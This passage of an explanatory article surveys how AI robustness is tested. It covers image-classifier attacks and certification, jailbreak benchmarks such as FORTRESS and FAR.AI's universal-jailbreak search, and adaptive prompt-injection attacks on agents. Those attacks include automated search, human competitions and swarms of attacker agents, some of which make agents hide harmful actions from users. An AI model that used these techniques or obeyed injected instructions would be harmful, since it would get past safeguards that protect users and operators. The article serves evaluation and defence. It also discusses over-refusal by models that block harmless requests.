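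Talluri's Auto-ART combines more than 50 attacks with a quick screening stage that checks for masked gradients and estimates robustness before the slower attacks begin. Talluri tested it on ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, all trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, and included other types of change, such as those limited by the sum of all changes to the image or by their Euclidean length. Average accuracy across the types was 12.3 points below the $\ell_\infty$ score, and accuracy on each model's worst type was 23.5 points below it. Carlini and colleagues would not call this a break, because the defences were never claimed to resist such changes. The drop is still a concern for someone deciding whether to deploy a model, though its size depends on how much change the tester allows for each type.

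The evidence for the screening stage is weaker. It detected 92% of twelve setups with known masking, but Talluri had chosen a threshold to reach that rate on the same twelve. The main warning sign responds to large gradients, whereas the vanished gradients described earlier are close to zero. Talluri also reports that the quick estimate ranked the ten models much as AutoAttack did, with an agreement of 0.82 (1 means identical order and 0 means no relation). However, three of the ten accuracies in that comparison don't match RobustBench's figures for those models. Using RobustBench's figures instead lowers the agreement to about 0.56, which is too low for a quick screen to replace the full attacks.

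### Proof instead of attack

Testing with an attack gives only an upper bound on a model's accuracy under the worst allowed changes. *Certified robustness* methods prove that no change within the budget can alter the model's answer on a given image. The share of images that are classified correctly and have such a proof is a lower bound on that accuracy.

A model's true robust accuracy lies between the accuracy proven for it and its measured accuracy under attack, and these two figures can be very close. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Croce and Hein's attacks left one model with 93.96% accuracy, and its developers had proved at least 93.32%. RobustBench lists a CIFAR-10 model with 32.24% proven accuracy and 32.64% under attack. That model, a small five-layer network, is a poor classifier even without an attack, labeling only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly.

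Exact verification doesn't scale well, so Talluri reserves it for networks with fewer than a million parameters. Verification software can also be wrong, and Talluri cites a benchmark that exposed bugs in three established tools.

*Randomized smoothing*, which Talluri credits to Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), gives up exactness to handle networks of any size. The system adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number in the picture, classifies many noisy copies and returns the most common answer. If that answer has a probability $p$ above one half, no change with a Euclidean length below

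$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can overturn it. $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point, in standard deviations, below which a share $p$ of a bell curve lies. For $\sigma=0.5$, with colour values running from 0 to 1, and $p=0.9$, it is 1.28 and $R$ is 0.64. In the worst case, the 10% of copies with a different answer all lie beyond a flat boundary 0.64 away from the picture. An attacker would have to move the picture that whole distance to bring half of the copies across.

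This is enough for RobustBench's separate Euclidean test, which has a budget of 0.5, but not for the $\ell_\infty$ test. Changing all 3,072 numbers by 8/255 produces a change with a Euclidean length of $\sqrt{3072}\times 8/255$, or about 1.74, and certifying robustness to a change that long would require $p$ to exceed 99.9% at the same noise level. The mismatch is worse for larger pictures because they contain more numbers. The tester also has to estimate $p$ from a sample. Even if 100 noisy copies all receive the same answer, the tester can be 99.9% confident only that $p$ is at least 93.3%, which limits the certificate to 0.75.

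Carlini and colleagues add that every certificate of this kind covers only the pictures in the test set. For new pictures, a certified score is still an estimate. Testers can make that estimate as precise as they like through sampling, which they cannot do with any number of attacks.

Formal proof is also the part of this field with an international standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2, which sets out how to select, apply and manage formal methods for proving robustness properties of neural networks. In January 2023, CEN/CENELEC was still developing a European adoption with identical text, *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*. The standard's stated scope is method, so a buyer or regulator would still have to choose the property, the budget and the share of pictures that need a proof. Talluri lists a companion document on statistical methods, ISO/IEC 24029-3, which had reached a draft ballot in February 2026.

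### A precise budget and an unambiguous error

Testing of image classifiers has progressed this far because a computer can check both parts of an attack. It can measure whether any pixel value has changed by more than 8/255 and compare the model's answer with the label. A change that small leaves a picture of a frog recognizable as a frog, so the label still applies and nobody has to judge whether the attack succeeded. Anyone with the model can repeat the test, and if a stronger attack lowers the model's score, the new score replaces the old one.

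These tests use a narrow threat model, in which attackers can make only small changes to an image, within a fixed budget. Stickers that defeated a road-sign classifier fall outside that budget because they change a few pixels a great deal. Carlini and colleagues defend the tests on the ground that a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too, though a model that passes may still fail against them. Language models are harder to test this way because no simple distance defines the budget, attackers can reword freely as they adapt to a defence, and someone has to decide whether the answer they obtain is harmful.

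## Testing language models with fixed sets of attacks

The simplest way to test language models without a measurable attack budget is to write a list of attacks in advance, run the same list against every model and count the successes. These attacks are *static*, because nobody adjusts them in response to the model's answers. If a suite has $n$ harmful requests $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and a list $A$ of attacks, the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeds is

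$$\hat R_A=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{a\in A}J\big(f(a(x_i))\big).$$

Here $a(x_i)$ is the request disguised by attack $a$, and $J$ equals 1 if a judge considers the model's answer harmful and 0 otherwise. The formula resembles adversarial risk, except that the attacker picks from a finite list instead of every possible change. Adding attacks to the list can raise the result but never lower it, so if the judge is right, a fixed suite gives a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve on those requests.

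### The parts of a fixed suite

A harmless example is a library assistant that must not reveal how detective novels end. Its testers might choose 50 novels and ask for each murderer's name, once plainly and once in each of ten disguises. The plain requests are a control, since a disguised request that succeeds is not evidence that the disguise works if the assistant also reveals the ending when asked plainly. A program could judge the answers by searching each one for the murderer's name. The testers would also need to ask harmless questions about the same novels, such as who the detective is, because otherwise an assistant that refused every question would get a perfect score.

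The same set of answers can produce very different success rates, depending on how they are counted. Suppose a suite uses ten disguises to ask a model for the endings of 50 novels, which it is supposed to keep secret. Each disguise works on five novels, and no two work on the same one. Only 10% of the 500 attempts succeed, but every ending leaks under one of the disguises, so the attacks break 100% of the requests. None of the disguises is a *universal jailbreak*, meaning a single reusable attack that works on most requests in a domain, because each works on only a tenth of the novels. Existing suites differ in which of these figures they report.

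Early benchmarks searched answers for phrases such as "sorry" to detect refusals, but this method can miss harmful answers. Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) point out in *FORTRESS* that a model may refuse at first and then comply in its second paragraph. Most suites now use language models as judges, and some give the judge a list of what a harmful answer would contain.

The harmless requests have to look a little like the harmful ones, or almost any model will answer them. Knight and colleagues give the example of a programmer who asks how to "kill" a Python thread, which means stopping part of a program. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page describes a set of 450 prompts, which pairs harmless requests that sound dangerous with unsafe lookalikes. The lab marks the set as saturated, meaning it no longer separates good models from better ones.

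HarmBench and JailbreakBench, both from 2024, were the first widely used common suites of this kind. HarmBench included a model trained to judge responses. JailbreakBench matched 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on similar topics and kept a public archive of successful attacks. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues combined HarmBench, XSTest and three other benchmarks in *HELM Safety* (2024) and ran them on 24 models. They wanted to standardise reporting, because each developer was publishing results on its own narrow selection of tests. They cite a review that counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which developers had used only 12 to evaluate state-of-the-art models by March 2024.

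### The MLCommons Resilience Gap

MLCommons, a consortium with members from industry and universities, compares each system with itself. According to MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, testers first measure how safely a system responds to hazardous requests without any disguise. For text systems they use AILuminate v1.0, which Ghosh, Frase and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, introduced as an industry-standard benchmark of AI product risk. They then apply a standard set of known jailbreak types, including role-play, misdirection and encoding, and measure safety again. The *Resilience Gap* is the difference:

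$$\text{Resilience Gap}=S_{\text{baseline}}-S_{\text{attack}}.$$

The same automated evaluator judges both rounds, so if it is slightly too strict or too lenient throughout, most of that error cancels out. An evaluator that was less accurate on disguised or encoded answers would still distort the gap between the rounds, because such answers are more common in the second round.

In version 0.5 of the MLCommons benchmark, the average safety score of 39 text systems fell by 19.81 percentage points under attack. Five systems that accept images as well as text lost 25.27 points on average. Thirty-five of the text systems dropped to a lower grade. The other four kept their grades, but MLCommons reports that none of the 39 matched its baseline score.

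A system can have a small gap and still be unsafe. Suppose one system's score falls from 95 to 80 under attack, and another's falls from 45 to 43. The second has the smaller gap, but the first is far safer both with and without the attack, so a report should give both scores as well as the gap. A developer could also shrink the gap by making a system refuse more requests of every kind, and MLCommons doesn't describe a set of harmless requests that would reveal this.

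MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* grades systems against a reference system but withholds their names, so buyers can't yet use the results to choose a product. Three systems earned "Very Good", meaning somewhat better than the reference, and none earned "Excellent". MLCommons calls v0.5 a draft and planned to release v1.0 in the first quarter of 2026, with a more accurate evaluator, more attacks and languages, and public leaderboards. It appears not to have done so by early December. Intelligibberish's *Why AI Safety Testing Can't Be Trusted* (2026) reports that in February MLCommons published a method that starts from a taxonomy of attacks. MLCommons was responding to weaknesses it saw in current jailbreak tests, such as results that other organisations can't reproduce and labels that vary from one run to the next.

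### FORTRESS and its harmless twins

FORTRESS, from the data and evaluation company Scale AI, pairs every harmful request with a harmless counterpart. Its public set has 500 adversarial requests: 180 about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 132 about political violence and terrorism, and 188 about crime and fraud. Experienced red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, wrote these requests in March and April 2025 while probing several companies' models. An attack developed against one model tends to work best on that model and related ones, so Knight and colleagues had about a fifth of the requests developed against each of four big developers' models and the remaining fifth against other developers' models. The red-teamers could adapt their requests to the models available that spring, but later models are tested on the same fixed list.

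One pair of requests concerns a famous robbery in Boston in 1950. The adversarial request asks how the thieves would get past modern security systems if the robbery took place today, and the other asks only what happened.

Each adversarial request has its own four to seven yes/no questions about whether the answer contains particular harmful content. Three language models from different developers answer every question, and the majority decides. If three of six questions get a "yes", the answer scores 50. The *average risk score* is the mean over all requests, and the *over-refusal score* is the percentage of harmless twins that the model refuses. The majority verdicts matched human verdicts in 89% of cases.

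Knight and colleagues tested 26 models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score, 14.09, but refused 21.8% of harmless requests. DeepSeek-R1 refused only 0.6% of them and had the highest risk score, 78.05. Models with lower risk scores tended to refuse more harmless requests, though some had a better balance than others. OpenAI's o1 had a risk score of 21.69 and refused 5.2% of harmless requests, while Gemini 1.5 Pro did comparatively badly on both measures. An attacker who could send each request to whichever model answered it most harmfully would reach a risk score of 89.

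Scale AI's *Fortress* leaderboard adds private requests, for a total of about 1,010, and covers models from late 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra has a risk score of 13.43, Gemini 4 Neon 14.24 and Claude Fable 5.2 15.60. These differences are too small to rank the three, since each score has a margin of error of one to two points. Google has improved most, from 61.68 for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the June 2025 version. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 12.96 on the larger set, slightly better than all three new models. The risk scores don't measure whether the new models also refuse a fifth of harmless requests, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did.

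Scale AI's over-refusal score doesn't count harmless requests that some providers' filters block before the model can respond, a flaw that matters more as developers add filters. Blocked adversarial requests get a harm score of zero, so a service that blocked everything would get a perfect zero on both scores. Counting blocked harmless requests as refusals would fix this, and it is reasonable because the user gets no answer whether a filter or the model stops the request.

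Knight and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Every attack is a single message, so the suite can miss weaknesses that appear only over a longer conversation. The red-teamers also lacked the specialist knowledge of real weapons makers. Some categories are small, and the one for illegal weapons has only nine requests, too few for a reliable score.

A suite can also merge safety and usefulness into one number. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) launched such an index on 1 December 2026. It combines four public evaluations, including versions of FORTRESS and the over-refusal test OR-Bench, with a new set of adversarial requests. The score is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless ones answered, with more weight on the first. A single score makes models easier to rank, but it doesn't show whether a model answers too many harmful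 requests or refuses too many harmless ones. A hospital would want to see the two shares separately, because its patients may have good reasons to ask about poisons and overdoses.

### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, looks for reusable attacks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) sets out the group's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0, and reports test results from June and July 2026. Under the standard, no known or easily discoverable version of a set of common jailbreaks should reliably get a model to give operational help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. It isn't a formal standard, because no recognised body has approved it.

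The test uses 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half of them, called DeepHarm, are technical requests that are harmful whatever reason the user gives. Timm and colleagues excluded requests that depend on a stated motive, because a user can leave the motive out. For example, someone planning a mass shooting can ask how to buy a gun without mentioning the purpose. Two outside experts reviewed each DeepHarm request. The other half, called Propensity, are less technical and openly harmful, and no outside experts rated them.

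Before trying any jailbreak, the testers sent each request to each model ten times and counted the request as answered if at least one reply was harmful. Grok 4.5 answered 15 of the 360 requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none. When asked to label the requests as harmful or harmless, the models called nearly all of them harmful or refused to process them. A jailbreak that succeeds on most of a domain's requests has therefore bypassed a safeguard that normally works.

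The attacks combine 67 techniques of four kinds. Twenty-three are core strategies, which carry the harmful request, for instance inside a role-play or an unfinished document. Another 21 add supporting material, such as a persona or a false claim of authority. A further 17 change the form of the text by encoding it, translating it or turning it into an image. The last six are fixed follow-up messages that the testers send after the model's first answer. Most techniques come from research papers, code repositories and online forums, but Timm and colleagues usually rewrote them, because developers tend to patch models against prompts that circulate widely. For the same reason, a tester who reuses the exact attacks archived in 2024 will probably underestimate the risk.

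These techniques allow more than 100 million valid combinations, which the testers call *variants*. They drew 1,000 variants at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together 500 more from techniques that tend to work. The variants in each pool are spread about evenly over the 23 core strategies.

Running all 1,500 variants on all 360 requests against four models would have taken 2.16 million trials, so the testers screened the variants in three stages. They treated each domain separately:

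| Stage | Requests in the domain | Successes needed to continue or pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 (50%) |
| 2 | 24 different ones | 12 (50%) |
| 3 | All 72 | 54 (75%) |

The first stage needed only 240,000 trials. If the eight requests are typical, a variant that works on 75% of requests has about a 97% chance of passing this stage, and one that works on 25% has about an 11% chance. The first stage therefore rejects few good attacks, and the later stages remove most of the weak ones that pass it. An automated judge decides whether each answer complies with the request, stays on topic and contains enough of the harmful details. It misses more jailbreaks than it wrongly reports.

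A variant that passes the third stage counts as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain. The next table counts each variant once, even if it passed in several domains.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert-built variants |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

More than three quarters of the expert's variants worked on Grok 4.5 in at least one domain, compared with about 6% of the random ones. The expert had not tailored them to any particular model, so a determined attacker could probably do better. Across the ten combinations of these two models with the five domains, the two pools' success rates nonetheless fell in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Random search is therefore a cheap way to find where a model is weak, though it greatly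 understates how weak. Finding one universal jailbreak this way would cost an attacker an estimated \$58 for Grok 4.5 and \$278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The results also varied by domain. Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models. Ten of the expert's variants had worked in biology on Grok 4.3, but none did on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the older models from Anthropic and OpenAI, had none.

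### What failing and passing mean

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch article, calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health". Timm and colleagues argue that failing is informative because the attacks are cheap and mostly public, and other developers already use publicly described defences against them. On this view, the developer of a model that fails could have prevented the weakness.

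This argument would be stronger if FAR.AI had also tested harmless requests. In the trials without jailbreaks, Claude Fable 5's service blocked every request before the model could answer. That is good protection if the filter recognises dangerous requests, but a filter that blocked nearly every chemistry question would produce the same result, and Timm and colleagues report no test that could distinguish the two. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly failed to stop reusable attacks, but the results don't show how much less useful they would have to become to match the other two.

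Timm and colleagues also didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate or would help a real attacker. They cite research that found jailbreaks once made models' answers worse, but that this effect disappears as models become more capable. A failure is therefore strong evidence that the safeguards don't work, but weaker evidence of how much harm would follow.

Passing the test proves much less than failing it. If none of 1,000 random variants works, the tester can be 95% confident only that fewer than 0.3% of such variants do. With over 100 million combinations available, 0.3% would still be more than 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The test also counts an attack only if it succeeds on at least 75% of a domain's requests. An attack that succeeds on 53 of 72 requests therefore doesn't count, though an attacker would find it nearly as useful as one that succeeds on 54.

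The most important limit of Version 1.0 is that it leaves out *adaptive* attacks, which use the target's responses to search for a prompt that works. Timm and colleagues say these can be especially effective against the best-defended models, where static attacks stop making progress. They left adaptive attacks out because a separate search for every variant and request would have cost too much. The omission matters most for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, since they withstood every attack on the list.

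The test also covers only closed models from four companies. The testers used ordinary chat requests and did not give the models tools or tasks as agents. Experts disagreed about some of the chemistry and explosives requests, which may have legitimate uses.

FAR.AI promised to add new models as developers released them, but it doesn't appear to have announced another round by early December 2026. The July results therefore don't cover GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2. Gray Swan, a security startup, partly fills the gap with its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which tests models with private sets of single-message and longer jailbreaks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons. In its November reports, Gray Swan put the chance that one attempt succeeds at 1.4% for chemical and 2.9% for biological weapons with GPT-6.2 Astra, and at 5.7% and 6.2% with Gemini 4 Neon. These are averages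 over attempts, so they don't show whether any single attack would work across a whole domain.

### Comparing the suites

| Suite | Harmful requests | Attacks | Main score | Harmless requests | Models named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLCommons v0.5 | AILuminate v1.0 (text) | Standard set of known jailbreak types | Fall in safety score under attack | None described | No |
| FORTRESS, from Scale AI | About 1,010, of which 500 are public | One handwritten attack per request | Average risk score, 0 to 100 | A twin for each public request | Yes |
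| FAR.AI Minimal Standard 1.0, from Timm and colleagues | 360 in five domains | 1,500 combinations of 67 techniques | Number of universal jailbreaks | None described | Yes |
| Artificial Analysis index | Drawn from several evaluations | Common adversarial techniques | Weighted average of correct refusals and correct answers | Yes | Yes |

Nobody can convert one suite's scores into another's. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in its test of Claude Fable 5, while the model's successor, Claude Fable 5.2, has a risk score of 15.60 on FORTRESS. Both results can be right, because FORTRESS includes fraud and political violence, which FAR.AI doesn't test, and the two suites count successful attacks differently. The FORTRESS average rises with every isolated success, while FAR.AI counts only attacks that work on at least three quarters of a domain.

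The suites also treat filters differently. FAR.AI tests each model through its developer's own service, with whatever filters the developer has installed. Artificial Analysis does the same for proprietary models but tests open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, without filters. This is a fair test of what someone could do with a downloaded copy, but it can make the model look worse than a filtered product built on it.

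A tester could combine the strengths of these suites by searching for reusable attacks, as FAR.AI does, and sending the same service harmless counterparts of those attacks, like the ones in FORTRESS. The tester should encode and translate some of the harmless prompts in the same ways as the attacks. Otherwise a developer could pass by blocking every message in an unusual format or a less common language, including those from patients who write to the hospital in their mother tongue.

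## Testing against attackers who adapt to the defence

A fixed list of attacks gives only a lower bound on what an attacker can do, and the true figure may be far higher. Developers can study a published list and train their models to resist it, whereas a real attacker sees the finished defence first and then decides what to try. An *adaptive attack* is one that somebody designs or adjusts for the particular defence it faces. If the attacker gets $B$ attempts at each of $n$ harmful requests, the share of requests on which at least one attempt succeeds is

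$$\hat R_{B}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{t\le B}J\big(f(a_{i,t}(x_i))\big).$$

Here $a_{i,t}$ is the attacker's $t$-th attempt at request $i$, which may depend on the system's answers to all the earlier ones.

Those answers can greatly reduce the number of attempts an attacker needs. Someone trying to open a combination lock with four ten-digit dials may need 10,000 attempts, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, they need at most 40. Language models give less clear feedback, but an attacker can still learn from a half-refusal or a filter's confidence score whether the last change helped.

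### Twelve published defences

*The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, tested twelve published defences against adaptive attacks. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, and none of the defences was robust.

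Some of these defences add instructions to the prompt, some train the model on known attacks, and others use a separate detector or a hidden signal that should reveal tampering. All the attacks repeated the same loop of proposing candidate texts, scoring the system's responses, and using the best candidates to improve the next proposals. One version trained an attacking model by trial and error, another asked a language model to rewrite the most promising texts, a third used gradients, and the fourth was a competition with more than 500 human participants. The researchers chose the versions they expected to work best against each defence.

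The next table gives results for prompt injection on 80 scenarios from the AgentDojo benchmark. The static attack is a template that comes with AgentDojo, and the search attack could query the system up to 800 times per scenario. All figures are percentages.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: static attack succeeds | Search attack succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed | GPT-5 Mini: static attack succeeds | Search attack succeeds |
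|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 74 | 0 | 75 |
| Spotlighting (prompt) | 28 | 99 | 75 | 0 | 47 |
| Prompt Sandwiching (prompt) | 21 | 95 | 73 | 0 | 69 |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26 | 94 | 72 | 0 | 75 |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28 | 90 | 59 | 0 | 56 |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0 | 71 | 39 | 0 | 49 |
| MELON (hidden signal) | 0 | 89 | 58 | 0 | 71 |

The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so a tester who relied on it would have given the undefended model a perfect score and could not have told whether any of the defences helped. The search attack does reveal differences between them. Spotlighting cut its success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, a drop too large to be chance, but made almost no difference on Gemini 2.5 Pro. PIGuard protected Gemini best, but the agent then completed barely half as many ordinary tasks.

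These results assume a threat model that favours the attackers, who had plenty of computing power and could see the detectors' confidence scores. A hospital could hide those scores and lock an account after repeated alarms. The researchers left out agents that plan all their actions before reading any untrusted text, because the attacks would have been bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Such agents can do fewer kinds of work, but they may suit a hospital that needs only a few fixed procedures. Detectors can still stop unsophisticated attackers, and a developer may fairly claim that much, but a near-zero score on a static test does not support a claim of robustness.

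### Harder to define, solve and evaluate

Better testing would have exposed many of these weaknesses sooner. But Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026, first released in 2025) that security problems in language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than those in image classifiers. They warn that another decade of research may bring little meaningful progress.

Nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer, and what a user may type has no limit comparable to the cap on pixel changes in image attacks. An attack can also succeed trivially, as when a model repeats a dangerous passage that the user has just pasted in, which gives the user no new information.

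Strong attacks on text are harder to find automatically because text is made of separate words. An attacker can't nudge a sentence in the direction that raises the loss, so programs search inefficiently and people still find many of the worst attacks. This also limits adversarial training, which depends on a program that can produce strong attacks. Certified defences are out of reach because they need a bounded set of changes to cover, and attacks on text aren't confined to one.

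Evaluations usually use another language model as the judge, and that judge can be wrong or be attacked itself. If a developer's output filter resembles the judge, both may miss the same harmful answers, and the defence then gets a near-perfect score even though those answers get through. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so someone repeating a test may unknowingly test a different system.

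Rando and colleagues discuss several objections. One is that the problems look harder only because researchers have moved from toy versions to real security. Another is that jailbreaks are the easier problem, since a model should never explain how to build a bomb, whatever the context, whereas an image classifier must still tell different objects apart. They reply that a user can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions, which makes such a rule difficult to define or check. They accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but think the progress is in average cases, with little improvement in the worst case.

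The argument about definitions is weaker for prompt injection, where a tester can often check directly whether, for example, the agent sent an email it should not have sent. For jailbreaks, a standard can set limits that the problem itself lacks, such as a maximum message length, a fixed number of attempts and a written list of forbidden details for each request. Rando and colleagues recommend such narrow, well-defined problems for scientific work. A system would have to pass such a test to be secure, but passing would fall far short of showing that it is secure, as is also true of image tests with a pixel budget.

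### From ten minutes to seven hours

The best evidence of progress comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its first public overview, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, draws on two years of testing (UK government, *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, 2025) and compares two leading systems released six months apart. AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier system and more than seven hours in the later one, about 40 times as long.

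Part of that increase arose because the experts only had to find and apply a public attack in the 10-minute case, but had to invent a new one for the later system. Just blocking the known attack could therefore have added some hours. But AISI credits several companies with adding layers of safeguards, including real-time monitoring, and its experts expect a novice would need far longer than they did.

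Two systems and one kind of misuse can't establish a general trend. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies (2025) calls the time experts need to jailbreak a model "a pretty rough metric". One model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among recent models from different companies, the time varied from about 30 minutes to five hours. More capable models weren't reliably safer, and in data from a public competition, general capability explained less than 10% of the variation in robustness. Davies attributes the gains in robustness mainly to companies' investment in safeguards.

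AISI has also found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. In 2026 it developed one for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. FAR.AI's static test that summer, which also covered cyber requests, found none for the same model. OpenAI had updated its safeguards after AISI's attack, so the two groups may have faced different defences. Still, the static result alone would not have shown a buyer that six hours of skilled work had recently been enough to break the model's safeguards.

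These figures fit the position of Rando and colleagues better than they might seem to. Needing seven hours instead of ten minutes is a real obstacle for a casual attacker, which is a good reason to reject the view that nothing has improved. It is a smaller obstacle for a determined group, and once someone has built a universal jailbreak, others can reuse it until the developer finds and blocks it.

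### Prompt injection tests for agents

AgentDojo gives an agent simulated tools and an ordinary task, and places the attacker's text in a tool's output. The tasks involve office work, Slack messaging, travel and banking. Software checks whether the agent has carried out the attacker's task, so the result doesn't usually depend on a judge's opinion. However, human judges settled some appeals in the competition for *The Attacker Moves Second*. The benchmark's own attacks don't adapt to the defence, and frontier models now resist nearly all of them.

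Public competitions are a source of new attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the AI Agent Red Teaming Challenge, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 with 44 scenarios. AISI and leading AI companies sponsored the challenge, and its attacks included both prompt injections and direct requests from malicious users.

A later competition focused on indirect prompt injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The 41 scenarios covered agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action and hid it from the user in its final answer. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at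 0.5% of attempts, and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%.

Only 0.5% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but participants still broke it in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. They broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Successes accumulated at a roughly steady rate for every model, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. Participants could read the whole conversation before the injection and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that real attackers usually lack, but they had only one turn to influence the agent.

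Dziemian and colleagues then replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time. No attack that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A replayed collection is therefore a poor test of a strong model if most of its attacks were developed against weak ones.

The competition has continued since then. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between the last quarter of 2025 and August 2026. By autumn, fewer than 1% of attacks replayed from the competition succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models, according to Google DeepMind's *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). The paper nevertheless finds that prompt injection is not a solved problem.

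Kurakin and colleagues built 100 scenarios in which the attacker wants an irrelevant but harmless action. In one, a user asks an agent to book a tutoring session, and text in the booking confirmation tries to make the agent record a blood-pressure reading. A model that would otherwise obey injected text might refuse a harmful action because it recognises the harm, and using harmless goals removes that effect. Harmless goals may also exaggerate the danger, since the model might have refused a harmful version. However, a series of harmless steps can add up to an attack.

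The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents, in eight teams of two, which shared notes and had 320 attempts per scenario in total. When the agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, they defeated Gemini 4 Argon itself in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34% within the full budget. They defeated Gemini 3.8 Flash in 90% and three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, in 99%. When the agents ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash or an older Flash model instead, Gemini 4 Argon withstood the first 150 attempts in every scenario, so a test that used only those attackers and stopped at 150 attempts would have missed its vulnerabilities.

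Kurakin and colleagues turned off Google's defences outside the model for these tests. In a separate trial on AgentDojo, they left the defences on and attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash, the weakest Gemini model in the study. Their method succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts. In the 2025 experiments, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro without a defence succeeded in at least half of the scenarios within 13 attempts. The attackers differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that deployed defences slow attackers down.

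| Test | Attacker | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 2025 | Static template | GPT-5 Mini, no added defence | 0% of scenarios |
| AgentDojo, 2025 | Automated search, up to 800 queries | GPT-5 Mini, no added defence | 75% of scenarios |
| Public competition, results from March 2026 | 464 people | 13 models | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts |
| Replay of that competition's attacks | 2,679 fixed attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% of attacks |
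| DeepMind scenarios, November 2026 | 16 cooperating agents, 320 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon, no outer defences | 34% of scenarios |

Staff at the US government's AI testing centre co-authored the competition paper, and the centre receives the full data. Its own agent-hijacking tests were still in development in May 2026.

### Putting an adaptive attacker into a standard

A standard could require testing by an automated attacker, a contracted team of experts or entrants in an open competition. Tests with a good automated attacker would be the easiest to repeat. AutoAttack serves this purpose for image classifiers. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) state that jailbreak testing has no equivalent, and they propose one in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*.

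Their method trains a small language model to write attacks. The model writes prompts, the target answers them, and a judge scores the answers for harm. Training then makes the model more likely to write prompts like the high-scoring ones, and the cycle repeats. The method needs no access to the target's inner workings, and it can attack a whole service, including its filters. On 40 requests not used in training, it succeeded on 72% against a model with the Circuit Breakers defence, while the best competing method reached 25%. Against GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial model behind an undisclosed filter, it succeeded on 85% or 92.5%, depending on which model the attacker had been trained against. The two competing methods tested on that service scored below 30%.

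When a person checked the answers, automated judges were found to overstate such success rates by up to 213%, or to about three times the corrected rate. The new method still beat its rivals after the correction, although a single author did all the labelling. It also seems weaker than a tailored attack, because *The Attacker Moves Second* reports 100% success against Circuit Breakers, though on different requests and with a different judge.

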